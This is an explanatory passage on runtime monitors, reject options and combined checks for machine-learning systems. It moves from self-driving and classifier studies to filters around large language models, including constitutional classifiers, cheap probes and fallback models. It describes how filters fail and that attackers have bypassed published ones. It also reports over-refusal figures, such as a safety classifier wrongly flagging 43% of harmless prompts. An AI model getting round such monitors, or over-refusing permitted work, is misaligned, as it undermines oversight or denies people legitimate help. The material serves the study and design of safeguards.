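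### When the monitor needs perception

The monitoring task in these experiments was easy because sensors directly measured the pendulum's state and the rover's distance from obstacles. A car's monitor has to identify which objects matter and predict how they will move, which conventional programs do badly. The safety argument then becomes circular, because checking the model's perception requires perception that engineers can already trust.

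The monitor could also be a learned model, as many out-of-distribution detectors are, but engineers would then have to assure the monitor instead of the main model. A learned monitor is also hard to train. The architects interviewed by Myllyaho and colleagues said that a learned output checker needs examples of the main model's errors, and that developers may have to break the main model to get enough. Fenn and colleagues are more optimistic about learned components that only make the switching decision. If engineers can specify that decision precisely, they may be able to prove mathematically that a network follows the specification.

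A monitor with its own sensors avoids some of the failures it would otherwise share with the main system. But Jha, Rushby and Shankar, cited by Fenn and colleagues, expect the main system's perception to be better resourced and more capable than the monitor's. They would have the monitor build its picture of the surroundings from the main system's sensors, which exposes both to the same sensor faults.

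Some monitors need little perception. Automatic ground collision avoidance, for example, takes control of an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground. Fenn and colleagues call the evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation "compelling" and cite a 2011 paper on such a system. However, terrain stays where the map shows it, so success here is little evidence that a monitor could reliably find a child between parked cars.

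Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, offer a more direct reply to the circularity objection. They build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose monitor finds obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It uses a conventional algorithm instead of a learned one. At distance *x*, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle whose height is at least

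*kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The monitor will detect an obstacle 0.7 metres tall from 50 metres away, but one 0.5 metres tall only from 30 metres. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s², it can stop within 30 metres from a speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h). That is therefore its highest safe speed if it has to stop for obstacles half a metre tall.

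As with the safety envelope, the monitor detects obstacles without identifying them. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary. It still holds for obstacles moving away from the car, which covers much motorway driving, but not for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

Perception Simplex can only respond with a full stop, and it brakes for obstacles beside the car's lane as well as in it. *Synergistic Simplex* makes the system less cautious by letting the monitor use the lane markings that the learned model detects. If an obstacle is in the next lane, the car only releases the accelerator. Safety standards normally forbid a trusted component from using such unverified model outputs.

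The researchers tested each design ten times in each scenario in a driving simulator. In every run, they made the learned driving model miss a stationary obstacle.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| *Synergistic Simplex* | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

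Because the researchers injected the error, the results measure how well each design tolerates a missed obstacle, not how often a model misses one. They also show that a cautious monitor can reduce availability, since Perception Simplex completed only one of ten routes on which the obstacle posed no threat.

In a separate simulator, the monitor passed the position of the missed obstacle to the driving software so it could plan a new path. The car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane, whereas in the first simulator it always stopped.

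Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane markings preserves the original guarantee, which covers cases where only obstacle detection fails. The proof relies on lane detection and obstacle detection being independent, meaning that neither uses the other's result. But in the experiment both came from the same neural network, so one cause, such as glare, could affect both. If the model misses an obstacle and also places it in the wrong lane, the car may only release the accelerator, whereas Perception Simplex would probably brake. The new design therefore gives up some protection outside the guarantee to reduce unnecessary stops.

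### Replacing uncertain values with cautious ones

If only one number is uncertain, a component can replace it with a safer one and let the rest of the system continue. This is called *value overriding*, and it is less drastic than switching to another function. Groß, Adler and colleagues propose four versions of it in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) and test them on lorries driving close together in a platoon.

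The safe gap between two vehicles is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance. The leader's braking distance from speed *v* is

*v*² / (2*μg*)

where *μ* is the friction between its tyres and the road and *g* is 9.81 m/s². High friction is the dangerous case, because the leader can then stop abruptly. At 20 m/s, it needs 25.5 metres to stop with a friction of 0.8, but only 18.5 metres with 1.1, the highest value the researchers considered possible. A follower that always assumes 1.1 therefore keeps 7 metres more distance than it needs on a road with a friction of 0.8. A model that estimates the friction could reduce the gap, but if its estimate is too low, the gap will be too short.

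The simplest version is the *uncertainty supervisor*. It receives one estimate and the probability that the estimate is too low. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the supervisor replaces the estimate with 1.1.

The *safety margin selector* receives the probability for every possible friction value and picks the lowest value that meets the threshold. Suppose the model's best estimate is 0.80 and the true value follows a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 0.02. The chance that the friction exceeds 0.895 is about one in a million, so the selector uses 0.895 if the threshold is one in a million. If the best estimate is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the selector has to use nearly 1.1, and the model is of no benefit.

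Each version also has an adaptive form, in which the threshold depends on the situation. In the simulation, the threshold was one in 100,000 when a driver was supervising and one in a million otherwise.

| Method | Average gap with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds | Average gap with a reaction time of 0.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume the worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| Use one uncertainty estimate for all situations | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
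| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

The best version shortened the gap by 4.3 metres at either reaction time, which is 29% of the shorter gap and 13% of the longer one. These figures are an upper limit on what a real system could expect from the same model, because the simulation had perfect uncertainty estimates, calculated from the same distribution that described the true friction. For a real model, showing with 95% confidence that the estimates are too low less than once in a million times would take about 3 million independent examples without a failure.

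Fenn and colleagues add that someone must establish the worst-case value independently of the model, and that the adaptive versions must recognise the situation correctly. That recognition may require the kind of trusted perception the system lacks.

Fenn and colleagues' main objection is that value overriding reduces the safety margin whenever the known uncertainty or risk seems low, whereas aviation's fail-safe principles require margins for conditions that nobody can foresee. Small reductions in many systems can also add up, making the airspace as a whole riskier than what regulators approved. They therefore consider the pattern unlikely to be acceptable in its current form, especially for critical functions.

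Groß and colleagues argue that always assuming the worst case would make many systems too inefficient to use. This argument is stronger for lorries, which save fuel and road space by driving close together, than for an aircraft function that already works with full margins. The designers could also meet part of the objection by dropping the most controversial feature, which is accepting more uncertainty in low-risk situations. It accounts for less than 0.3 of the 4.3 metres saved.

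### Enlarging bounding boxes

The same approach can correct positions as well as single values. An object detector marks each object in an image with a rectangle called a bounding box, and the software that plans the car's path may treat everything outside the boxes as free space. If a box covers only the left half of a pedestrian, the planned path may go through the right half. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) therefore defines a detection as safe only if the predicted box contains the whole pedestrian. The paper proposes *safety post-processing*, a step that enlarges every box, instead of retraining the detector.

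Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, calculated how much enlargement is enough. They start from intersection over union, a common measure of accuracy that divides the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two cover together. If this ratio is always at least *α*, then multiplying the width and height of the predicted box by

(2 − *α*) / *α*

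while keeping its centre fixed guarantees that it covers the true box.

The formula comes from the worst case. Suppose the true box is 200 pixels wide and the predicted box covers only its left half, so the ratio is 0.5. The centre of the predicted box is then 50 pixels from the object's left edge and 150 from its right edge. To cover the whole object, the box has to extend 150 pixels from its centre instead of 50, so it must be enlarged by a factor of 3. The formula gives the same factor, (2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3.

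Tripling the box's width and height makes its area nine times as large, so it may cover free lanes on either side. To see how often boxes need this much enlargement, Schuster and colleagues tested a detector on simulated street scenes and measured the factor needed to cover each car's width.

| Lowest ratio allowed | Factor from the formula | Largest factor measured | Average factor measured |
|---|---|---|---|
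| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

Most boxes needed very little enlargement, so the guarantee makes nearly all of them much too large. A more accurate detector reduces this excess. The planning software may also keep a buffer around every object, which engineers can count towards the enlargement. If the ratio is always at least 0.9, a buffer of 0.82 metres on each side covers even the widest view of a car without any enlargement.

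Schuster and colleagues present the formula as an improvement on factors measured from data, which hold only if future images resemble the measured ones. The formula itself does not depend on data, but it assumes that the ratio stays above 0.5, which engineers know only from tests. An unusual image may produce a box that overlaps the object by much less.

The assumption also excludes the most dangerous error, which is missing a pedestrian completely. There is then no box to enlarge, and the planning software treats the space as free. Schuster and colleagues leave missed objects to future work. Fenn and colleagues suggest adding a second detection channel with different sensors and a different method, and comparing the two results. This helps only if at least one channel detects the pedestrian.

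## How combined checks perform, and why they fail together

A second check helps only with errors that the first one misses. If both miss the same errors, adding the second hardly makes the system safer, and it may still reject correct predictions that the first would accept. Khokhar and colleagues measured both effects in 2025, when they tested seven ways of adding checks to classifiers.

### Measuring a classifier with checks

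Checks split a classifier's answers into four groups: right answers released, right answers needlessly rejected, wrong answers released and wrong answers rejected. The table shows these groups for 1,000 records of network traffic, which a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) classifies as normal or as attacks.

| | Forest is right | Forest is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 752 | 25 | 777 |
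| Rejected | 125 | 98 | 223 |
| Total | 877 | 123 | 1,000 |

The forest alone is right on 87.7% of records. With the checks, the system keeps an accuracy of 75.2%, rejects 22.3% of records and has a residual error of 2.5%, down from 12.3%. The two ratios used earlier to judge a rejector come out as:

errors removed = rejected errors / all errors = 98 / 123 ≈ 80%

justified rejections = rejected errors / all rejections = 98 / 223 ≈ 44%

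Either ratio is misleading by itself. A check that rejects every prediction removes all the errors, but only 12.3% of its rejections are justified. If it rejects just one prediction, and that prediction is wrong, 100% of its rejections are justified but 122 errors remain.

### Nine architectures

The study describes nine architectures, most of them adapted from older fault-tolerant systems.

| Architecture | When it withholds a prediction |
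|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | The classifier's built-in trust score is too low |
| Watchdog timer | The classifier takes unusually little or unusually much time |
| Input processor | An input check flags the input |
| Output processor | The top probability is too low, or the probabilities are too evenly spread |
| Safety wrapper | A component that sees the input, the output and perhaps the classifier's internal values finds too much uncertainty |
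| Recovery blocks | Every classifier in a sequence, each with its own checks, rejects the input |
| Voting | Fewer than *k* of *n* classifiers agree |
| Weighted voting | Too few agree, after more reliable classifiers get more weight |
| Stacking | A further classifier, which receives the others' answers and trust scores, is too unsure |

The researchers tested a safety wrapper that combined an input check with a confidence threshold and rejected a prediction if either one flagged it. They left out the watchdog timer because normal running times depend on the hardware, and the self-checking classifier because common algorithms have no suitable built-in score.

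### The data and the simulated unknown inputs

Three of the datasets are tables with hundreds of thousands of records: network traffic with attacks, a computing system with software errors, and a metro control system with air and oil leaks. The classifiers had to label each record as normal or anomalous. To simulate unknown inputs, the researchers removed some kinds of anomaly, such as oil leaks and three of the six types of attack, from the training data but left them in the test data. These unknown anomalies made up 20% of the test records for network traffic, 12% for the metro and 8% for the computing system.

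The other three datasets contain small images of flowers, facial expressions and food. For these datasets, the researchers made unknown inputs by rotating images, changing their colours, adding noise, making adversarial changes, and generating new images with a neural network. They report that these unknown inputs made up 20% of the test images.

The output processors rejected any prediction with a probability below 0.8. The researchers chose this threshold after seeing the experimental results, because it gave a reasonable number of rejections. The results may therefore be somewhat better than with a threshold fixed in advance.

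### One wrapper, three results

The same safety wrapper around a random forest performed very differently on the three tables.

| Data | Error of the forest alone | Residual error | Rejected | Justified rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 44% |
| Metro | 12.6% | Below 0.1% | 12.6% | 99% |
| Computing system | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 52% |

On the metro data, the wrapper removed nearly every error and rejected almost no correct predictions. Almost all of the forest's errors were apparently oil leaks misclassified as normal operation, and the input check detected every oil leak. On the network data, more than half of the predictions the wrapper rejected were correct.

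The computing system is another example of how unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to wrong predictions. The input check worked well, since nearly everything it rejected was an unknown anomaly, but the forest would have labelled about a third of the rejected records correctly.

The share of rejections that are justified also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. On the network data, the wrapper rejected 79% of the wrong predictions and 14% of the right ones. If the wrapper kept those rates with a classifier that was wrong 1% of the time, about 1 in 19 rejections would be justified.

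### A threshold that does nothing

The 0.8 threshold never rejected a prediction by the decision tree on any of the three tables. With the standard settings the researchers used, a tree keeps splitting the training data until each group contains a single class. It then reports a probability of 1 for every prediction, so no threshold can separate the wrong predictions from the correct ones.

Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get a probability, had the opposite problem. On the network data, the same threshold cut its error from 24.5% to 1.7%, but only by rejecting 62.1% of all records.

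Setting the threshold separately for each classifier can help. In a 2024 paper on the same three tables, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues also tried setting it at the value below which 15% of a classifier's probabilities fell on held-out data. For the random forest on network traffic, the 0.8 threshold rejected 0.1% of records. The new threshold rejected 9.7% and cut the error from 12.3% to 3.9%. Of the records it rejected, 87% would have been misclassified. The forest generally gave its wrong predictions lower probabilities than its correct ones, but nearly all the probabilities were above 0.8.

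On the metro data, the new threshold reduced the error from 12.6% to 11.4%. The forest classified oil leaks as normal with high confidence, so its probabilities gave no warning.

### What the input checks had learned

The strength of the metro result depends on how the researchers trained the input checks. Most novelty checks are trained only on familiar data, but these were ordinary classifiers. The 2024 paper describes the input check as a two-class model that classifies inputs as known or unknown. Such a model needs training examples of both classes, and neither paper says where the unknown examples came from.

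They may have been further records of the anomalies that the researchers had hidden from the main classifier. In that case, the check had been trained on oil leaks and the forest had not. The check would then resemble the oracle that Li and colleagues built to find the limits of novelty detection, and the metro result would show only that a model can learn to recognise oil leaks from examples. Engineers who had those examples could have trained the forest on them instead.

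The result is far more impressive if the check learned from other kinds of unknown input. The near-perfect separation fits the first explanation better but does not prove it. Until someone settles the question, it is safer to read the best figures as an upper limit on what an input check could do against a failure nobody has recorded.

For the image experiments, the study reports that a check around one network, DenseNet, rejected only 3.2% of test images on average but 83% to 99% of unknown images. If unknown images made up 20% of the test set, rejecting those images alone would bring the overall rejection rate to at least 16%. The two figures cannot describe the same test set. The image experiments are better evidence about the confidence threshold, which left DenseNet with a residual error of 5.1% but rejected 32.7% of images.

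### Recovery blocks

A system that rejects a third of its inputs is often useless. Khokhar and colleagues therefore tested architectures that use several classifiers to recover some of the rejected cases.

Recovery blocks run the classifiers one after another and release the first answer that passes its checks. The sequence rejects an input only if every classifier's answer fails, so changing the order does not change how many inputs it rejects. The order determines which classifier's answer is released when several would pass.

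The decision tree never rejects anything because its threshold is useless. If it comes first, the other blocks never run, and the sequence has the tree's average error of 10.4%. If it comes last, it answers only what all the others have rejected. The researchers therefore recommend starting with cautious classifiers that reject a lot and rarely make mistakes, and also running fast classifiers first to save time. These two rules conflict when the most cautious classifier is slow.

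Their main sequence for the tables had four blocks, each with a different classifier. But the four blocks shared two input checks.

| Block | Main classifier | Input check | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistic regression | Extra trees (a variant of the random forest) | Yes |
| 2 | Boosted trees | Linear discriminant analysis | Yes |
| 3 | Random forest | Linear discriminant analysis | No |
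| 4 | Decision tree | Extra trees | No |

The third block was almost redundant because it used the same input check as the second. The second rejected 16.9% of records on average, and the third could answer only about 1% of records that the second had rejected. The whole sequence rejected the records that both input checks flagged, about 11% of all records.

In a second version, the researchers added the decision tree with its confidence threshold at the end of the sequence. The tree answered the remaining 11%, so this version rejected nothing. The first version had rejected between 48% and 98% of the unknown anomalies, depending on the table. A final block that always answers removes the reject option for the inputs that every earlier check had flagged.

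Khokhar and colleagues recommend recovery blocks when accuracy matters most and input processors when the system can tolerate more missing answers. Accuracy is a poor reason to choose the second version of the sequence for a safety function, because that version gives more correct answers but also releases more wrong ones.

### Voting

In voting, the classifiers run in parallel and the system releases an answer if at least *k* of *n* agree. Voting had the lowest residual error of all the architectures on both tabular and image data, but it also withheld many correct predictions.

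Weighted voting gives each classifier a weight of 1 minus its residual error. For the five classifiers that voted on the tables, the weights ranged from about 0.90 to 0.98, so the most reliable vote counted only about 10% more than the least reliable. It also rejected many errors, but accuracy fell.

How well voting exposes errors depends partly on the number of classes. Two classifiers that misread a picture of food may name different dishes, and the disagreement exposes the error. But when a record can only be normal or anomalous, any two classifiers that misjudge it give the same wrong answer. Voting on a two-class task can therefore catch an error only if enough of the other classifiers get the input right or reject it.

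### Stacking

Stacking replaces the vote with a second classifier, here a random forest, that learns to combine the answers and trust scores. On the tabular datasets, it was the only architecture that made more correct predictions than the classifier alone. It had learned that a record the other components reject is probably an anomaly, so it answered "anomaly" instead of rejecting. On the metro data, this gave nearly perfect accuracy.

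That success depends on how the researchers simulated unknown inputs. In the tables, every unknown input was an attack, a software error or a leak, so "unknown" always meant "anomalous". On a real network, a harmless new program also produces unfamiliar traffic, and a stacked classifier that treats unfamiliar inputs as anomalous would report an attack. Stacking did not do particularly well on images. An image unlike the training data could belong to any of the seven to ten classes, so rejecting it does not indicate the right class.

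### A monitor trained on other datasets

The doctoral thesis *Software Architectures for Trustworthy Classifiers* (Khokhar, 2026) includes these experiments and adds a monitor called SPROUT, which also appears in the journal paper *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026). SPROUT doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. It computes several measures of uncertainty, such as how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities, whether other models make the same prediction, and whether the classifier gives similar training examples the same label. Another model then uses these measures to accept or reject the prediction.

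This deciding model learned from the mistakes of nine classifiers on 26 tables, more than 13 million predictions in all. Khokhar then tested it on tables it had not seen, a stronger test than the one for the input checks, although some of the measures must still learn from each new table's training data.

On one tabular dataset of network traffic, logistic regression was wrong 22.63% of the time. The SPROUT monitor rejected 22.64% of its predictions, and all the remaining ones were correct. Results on images were more varied. SPROUT cut one classifier's error rate on pictures of food from 16.7% to 3.3%, but helped only a little with flowers and faces. It also made classification about four to five times slower, which could use up the time a car needs for its fallback.

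On tabular data, comparisons with other models accounted for 87% of the total importance of the measures. Those models are trained on the same data as the classifier. If that data has no examples of a kind of attack, the classifier and the other models may all label that attack as normal traffic.

The thesis acknowledges that its simulated unknown inputs only approximate real ones, and that it gives no confidence intervals for its comparison of the architectures. Small differences between architectures are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

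### When misses multiply

Safety arguments for layered checks often multiply. If one check misses 5% of the classifier's errors and another also misses 5%, the two together should miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. This assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely than usual to miss an error that the first has missed. The general rule is

both miss = (first misses) × (second misses, given that the first has missed)

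Suppose engineers measure the two checks together and find that 2% of errors get past both. That is eight times the 0.25% they expected. The second check misses 5% of all errors but 40% of those that get past the first, which are the only errors the system needs it to catch.

Adding more checks may not help. If the 2% consists of errors that look ordinary in every respect, a third and a fourth check will miss them too. Voting among classifiers has the same limit. Three classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs produce a wrong majority on about 0.7% of inputs if their errors are independent. If 2% of inputs mislead all three and only their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 2.3%.

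Checks can fail together even if they have no parts in common, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose each check misses 1% of the easy errors, which make up 90% of the total, and 41% of the hard ones. Each then misses 5% overall. Even if the checks are independent within each group, together they miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 1.7%

That is nearly seven times 0.25%. But if a different tenth of the errors is hard for the second check to catch, the two together miss only about 0.09%, which is less than the 0.25% expected from independent checks. Designers should therefore look for checks with different weaknesses, not just checks built by different people.

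### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence on conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without working together. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

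The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million test cases. Individually, 23 of them, including six that never failed, gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. Yet at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two cases. This was far more than independent failures could explain, and the researchers rejected the assumption of independence for these programs at 99% confidence.

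The experiment shows that separate development is not enough to justify multiplying failure rates. It does not show that extra versions are useless, since most single failures affected only a minority of the programs. Because it used one problem and student programmers, it cannot establish how strongly other programs' failures are linked.

Machine-learning models have more in common than those programs did, because they often learn from the same data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.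 Replacing weak models in a vote with better ones may therefore make each model's vote more reliable but the remaining errors harder to detect.

### Joint failures in the classifier study

Khokhar and colleagues measured joint failures with the double-fault rate, the share of inputs on which two classifiers both release a wrong answer. They describe the rates for their chosen components as very low. Even a double-fault rate of a few per cent has to be compared with the rate that independent errors would produce.

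For the tables, the researchers considered a decision tree and a logistic regression, each with only the 0.8 threshold. On average, the tree released wrong answers for 10.4% of records and the regression for 8.4%. If their errors had been independent, both would have released wrong answers for about 0.8% of records, but the measured rate was about 6%, or seven times as high. The highest rate possible, given how often each classifier erred on each table, was 6.9%, so the two failed together nearly as often as they could have.

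The two algorithms work very differently, so the most likely cause is their training data. It lacked the hidden anomalies, a gap that choosing a different algorithm does not fill, and both algorithms probably mistook many of those anomalies for normal records.

The image classifiers also failed together. DenseNet and another network, InceptionV3, released wrong answers for 5.1% and 6.5% of images, and both were wrong on about 4%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.3%, though this comparison is rough because the figures are averages over three datasets. A second network would not have exposed most of DenseNet's remaining errors.

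The study's other measure of diversity, disagreement, is less useful. The paper defines it as the share of inputs on which two classifiers give different outputs. By that definition, the decision tree and a wrapped logistic regression should disagree on at least 35% of records, because the regression rejected 35% and the tree rejected none, but the reported disagreement is 28%. The figures fit a different definition, the share of inputs that one classifier gets right and the other does not. Under that definition, a classifier can seem diverse merely because it rejects many inputs.

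Checks that measure different things did much better. The safety wrapper misses an error only when the input check and the threshold both miss it, so the study's results can be used to test directly whether multiplying their separate miss rates gives the wrapper's miss rate. The table gives the share of logistic regression's errors that each check missed.

| Data | Input check misses | Threshold misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
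|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 79% | 7% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Metro | 17% | 88% | 15% | 8.5% |
| Computing system | 63% | 75% | 47% | 44% |

Multiplication gives a fair estimate here, and on the metro data it is too pessimistic. The input check catches unfamiliar records and the threshold catches doubtful predictions, which are mostly different errors. However, the input check may have learned from examples that the classifier never saw, which would have given it an advantage that a check for truly new failures would lack.

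A layer can also be independent of the others and still not be worth adding. On the network traffic, adding the input check to the threshold reduced the residual error only from 1.7% to 1.5%, because the check missed most of the regression's errors.

### Common causes

Each of these joint failures has a cause that designers can look for. The decision tree and the logistic regression shared training data. The second and third recovery blocks rejected the same records because they shared an input check. Two checks can also share a sensor, as when a car's classifier and novelty check both receive images through the same dirty lens. Finally, an input may be hard for every method, as the launch problem was for programmers who had never met.

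Running the monitor in its own virtual machine, as was done for the pendulum, removes none of these causes. A rule that compares the model's output with a map helps more, because it doesn't use the same image or training data as the model. But the map and the model can still both be wrong where new roadworks appear in neither the map nor the training images.

Engineers can avoid assuming that checks fail independently by measuring how often they fail together, but this takes far more data than testing each check separately. To show with 95% confidence that one check misses fewer than 5% of errors, they need about 60 wrong predictions, all of which the check catches. To show that two checks together miss fewer than 0.25%, they need about 1,200 wrong predictions, each caught by at least one check. If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, that means labelling about 120,000 inputs. Because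 labelling is expensive, engineers may be tempted to test the checks separately and multiply their miss rates.

### False alarms add up

When any one of several checks can reject a prediction, their false alarms accumulate. If *n* independent checks each reject a share *f* of the correct predictions, together they reject

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Number of checks | Correct predictions rejected, 1% each | Correct predictions rejected, 5% each |
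|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% |

Combined checks reject fewer correct predictions in total if they tend to reject the same ones. This is the one benefit of similar checks, which are also more likely to miss the same errors. Checks with different weaknesses protect better but can reduce availability more. In Dario and colleagues' landing system, each monitor caught different threats, but together they rejected too much.

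An extra check can stop more errors, but it can also reject many correct predictions. In the 2024 paper by Zoppi and colleagues, a random forest on network traffic with the adjusted threshold alone rejected 9.7% of records and left an error of 3.9%. Adding an input check raised rejections to 24.5% and cut the error to 2.3%, so the system lost about eight more correct predictions for each additional error it stopped. With logistic regression and the 0.8 threshold, the 2025 study implies a loss of about 50 correct predictions for each additional error stopped.

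Designers can reduce false alarms by having the system reject a prediction only when more than one check flags it, but then the system misses more errors. The next table assumes independent checks that each miss 5% of errors and reject 5% of correct predictions.

| Rule for rejecting | Errors missed | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two checks flags the prediction | 0.25% | 9.75% |
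| Both of two checks flag it | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| At least two of three checks flag it | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The safety wrapper follows the first rule. Recovery blocks are closer to the second, since every block must reject the input. The third rule looks like the best compromise, but it depends heavily on the checks failing independently. If all three checks miss the same 2% of errors, the system misses at least that 2%.

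The fallback must handle the rejections from all the checks combined, and teams that test only their own check won't see that total. Take the screening service described earlier, which has 300 patients a day and a specialist who can review 40 cases a day. A check that wrongly rejects 5% of patients sends the specialist about 15 unnecessary cases a day, which is manageable. Three such checks, if independent, send about 43, which exceeds the specialist's capacity even before counting the patients whom the software did get wrong.

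## The same patterns around large language models

A large language model accepts and can return any text. If developers connect it to tools, it becomes an agent that can also send emails, run programs or make payments. A schema can check a message's length or format, but not whether the request is harmful. Harmful and harmless requests may use almost the same words. For example, a student and someone planning an attack may both ask how a virus enters a cell. The input check is therefore usually another learned model, which also makes mistakes.

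Actions are easier to check than text. To send an email, an agent fills in named fields such as the recipient and the subject, and a fixed rule can block every recipient outside the company. The rule works regardless of why the agent chose that recipient. It does not check the body of the email, which is still open-ended text.

### Refusal, block and abstention

A chat service may withhold an answer for different reasons, though the user often sees a similar message. In a refusal, the model itself generates the message that it cannot help, because developers trained it to do so. In a block, a separate component stops the request or the answer. In an abstention, the system gives no answer because it does not have one.

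| | Reason | What decides | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The request seems harmful | The model | An explanation, or help with a safer version of the task |
| Block | The request or the answer seems harmful | A separate component | A less capable model, or a person who can check the user's purpose |
| Abstention | The answer is unknown | The model, or a rejector around it | A search, a question to the user, or an expert |

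A refusal is an integrated reject option, so engineers cannot test or replace it separately from the model. A separate filter may catch a harmful request that the model misinterprets and therefore does not refuse.

A filter can also return a code that other software recognises, whereas refusals and abstentions usually arrive as ordinary sentences. Software that mistakes an abstention for a refusal, or the reverse, may choose the wrong fallback. For example, passing a dangerous request to a weaker model can make sense because that model is less able to help with it, but passing on an unanswered factual question risks a wrong answer.

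### Filters on prompts and answers

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls its filters constitutional classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It works as follows:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. Recipes for mustard are permitted, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
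2. A language model writes example prompts and answers of each kind, then rewords and translates them.
3. Developers train two classifiers on these examples, adding harmless ones to keep false alarms down.
4. In operation, the input classifier scores each prompt. If the score is too high, the system blocks the prompt.
5. The output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or part of one) and estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score gets too high, the system stops the answer there.

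The output classifier has to assess unfinished answers because chat services display text while the model is still generating it. A classifier that ran only on complete answers would either delay every answer or act after the user had read it.

Staff can respond to a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new examples. But the classifiers, like the rule-based safeguard, depend on somebody anticipating the kind of harm.

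In a test with 10,000 artificial attack prompts, 86% succeeded against the model without classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded against the model with them. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both drawbacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their classifier reads each answer together with the conversation, because an answer can look harmless without the question. Running it on every exchange would take a lot of compute, so a lighter check screens all traffic first and passes on only suspicious exchanges. This check can use a linear probe, a weighted sum of values that the main model has already computed.

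Suppose the full classifier adds 50% to the computation for each exchange it checks, and the cheap check adds 0.2% to every exchange. If the cheap check sends 2% of exchanges to the full classifier, the average added computation is 0.2% + 2% × 50% = 1.2%. The paper reports a similar saving, with 40 times less computation than running the full classifier on all traffic. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic.

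The first check needs a low threshold, because a harmful exchange that it misses never reaches the full classifier. The low threshold is acceptable because a false alarm leads only to a second check, not to a refusal.

Determined attackers have bypassed published filters, including those of Claude Fable 5. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned in July 2026 with a new classifier after one such bypass.

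### Wrongly blocked requests

Other filters stop many more harmless requests. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) reports that Llama Guard 4, a publicly available safety classifier, missed 7.88% of 520 adversarial prompts and wrongly flagged 43.08% of 520 harmless ones.

This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%. Most ordinary traffic is about subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets, far from any forbidden topic, so a filter can have a tiny overall error rate and still obstruct a toxicologist every day. The 0.05% also includes any requests the system correctly refused.

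Slater also built a system that writes its own filter rules. A language model judges every answer before the user sees it. When it finds a harmful one, another model writes a rule so that the input filter can stop similar prompts earlier. In five trials with 520 adversarial prompts each, an average of 0.27% got through. The input filter alone stopped 68.5% of new attacks, leaving the rest for the judge to catch.

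The input filter wrongly blocked an average of 1.54% of harmless prompts. The judge's results on 400 test examples, half of them harmful, imply that it wrongly flagged about eight of the 200 harmless ones, or 4%. When Slater placed the system behind Llama Guard 4, no attacks got through, but the combination kept Llama Guard's high rate of false alarms.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that send some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners with some of these safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so only the components around the model make Fable 5 suitable for the public.

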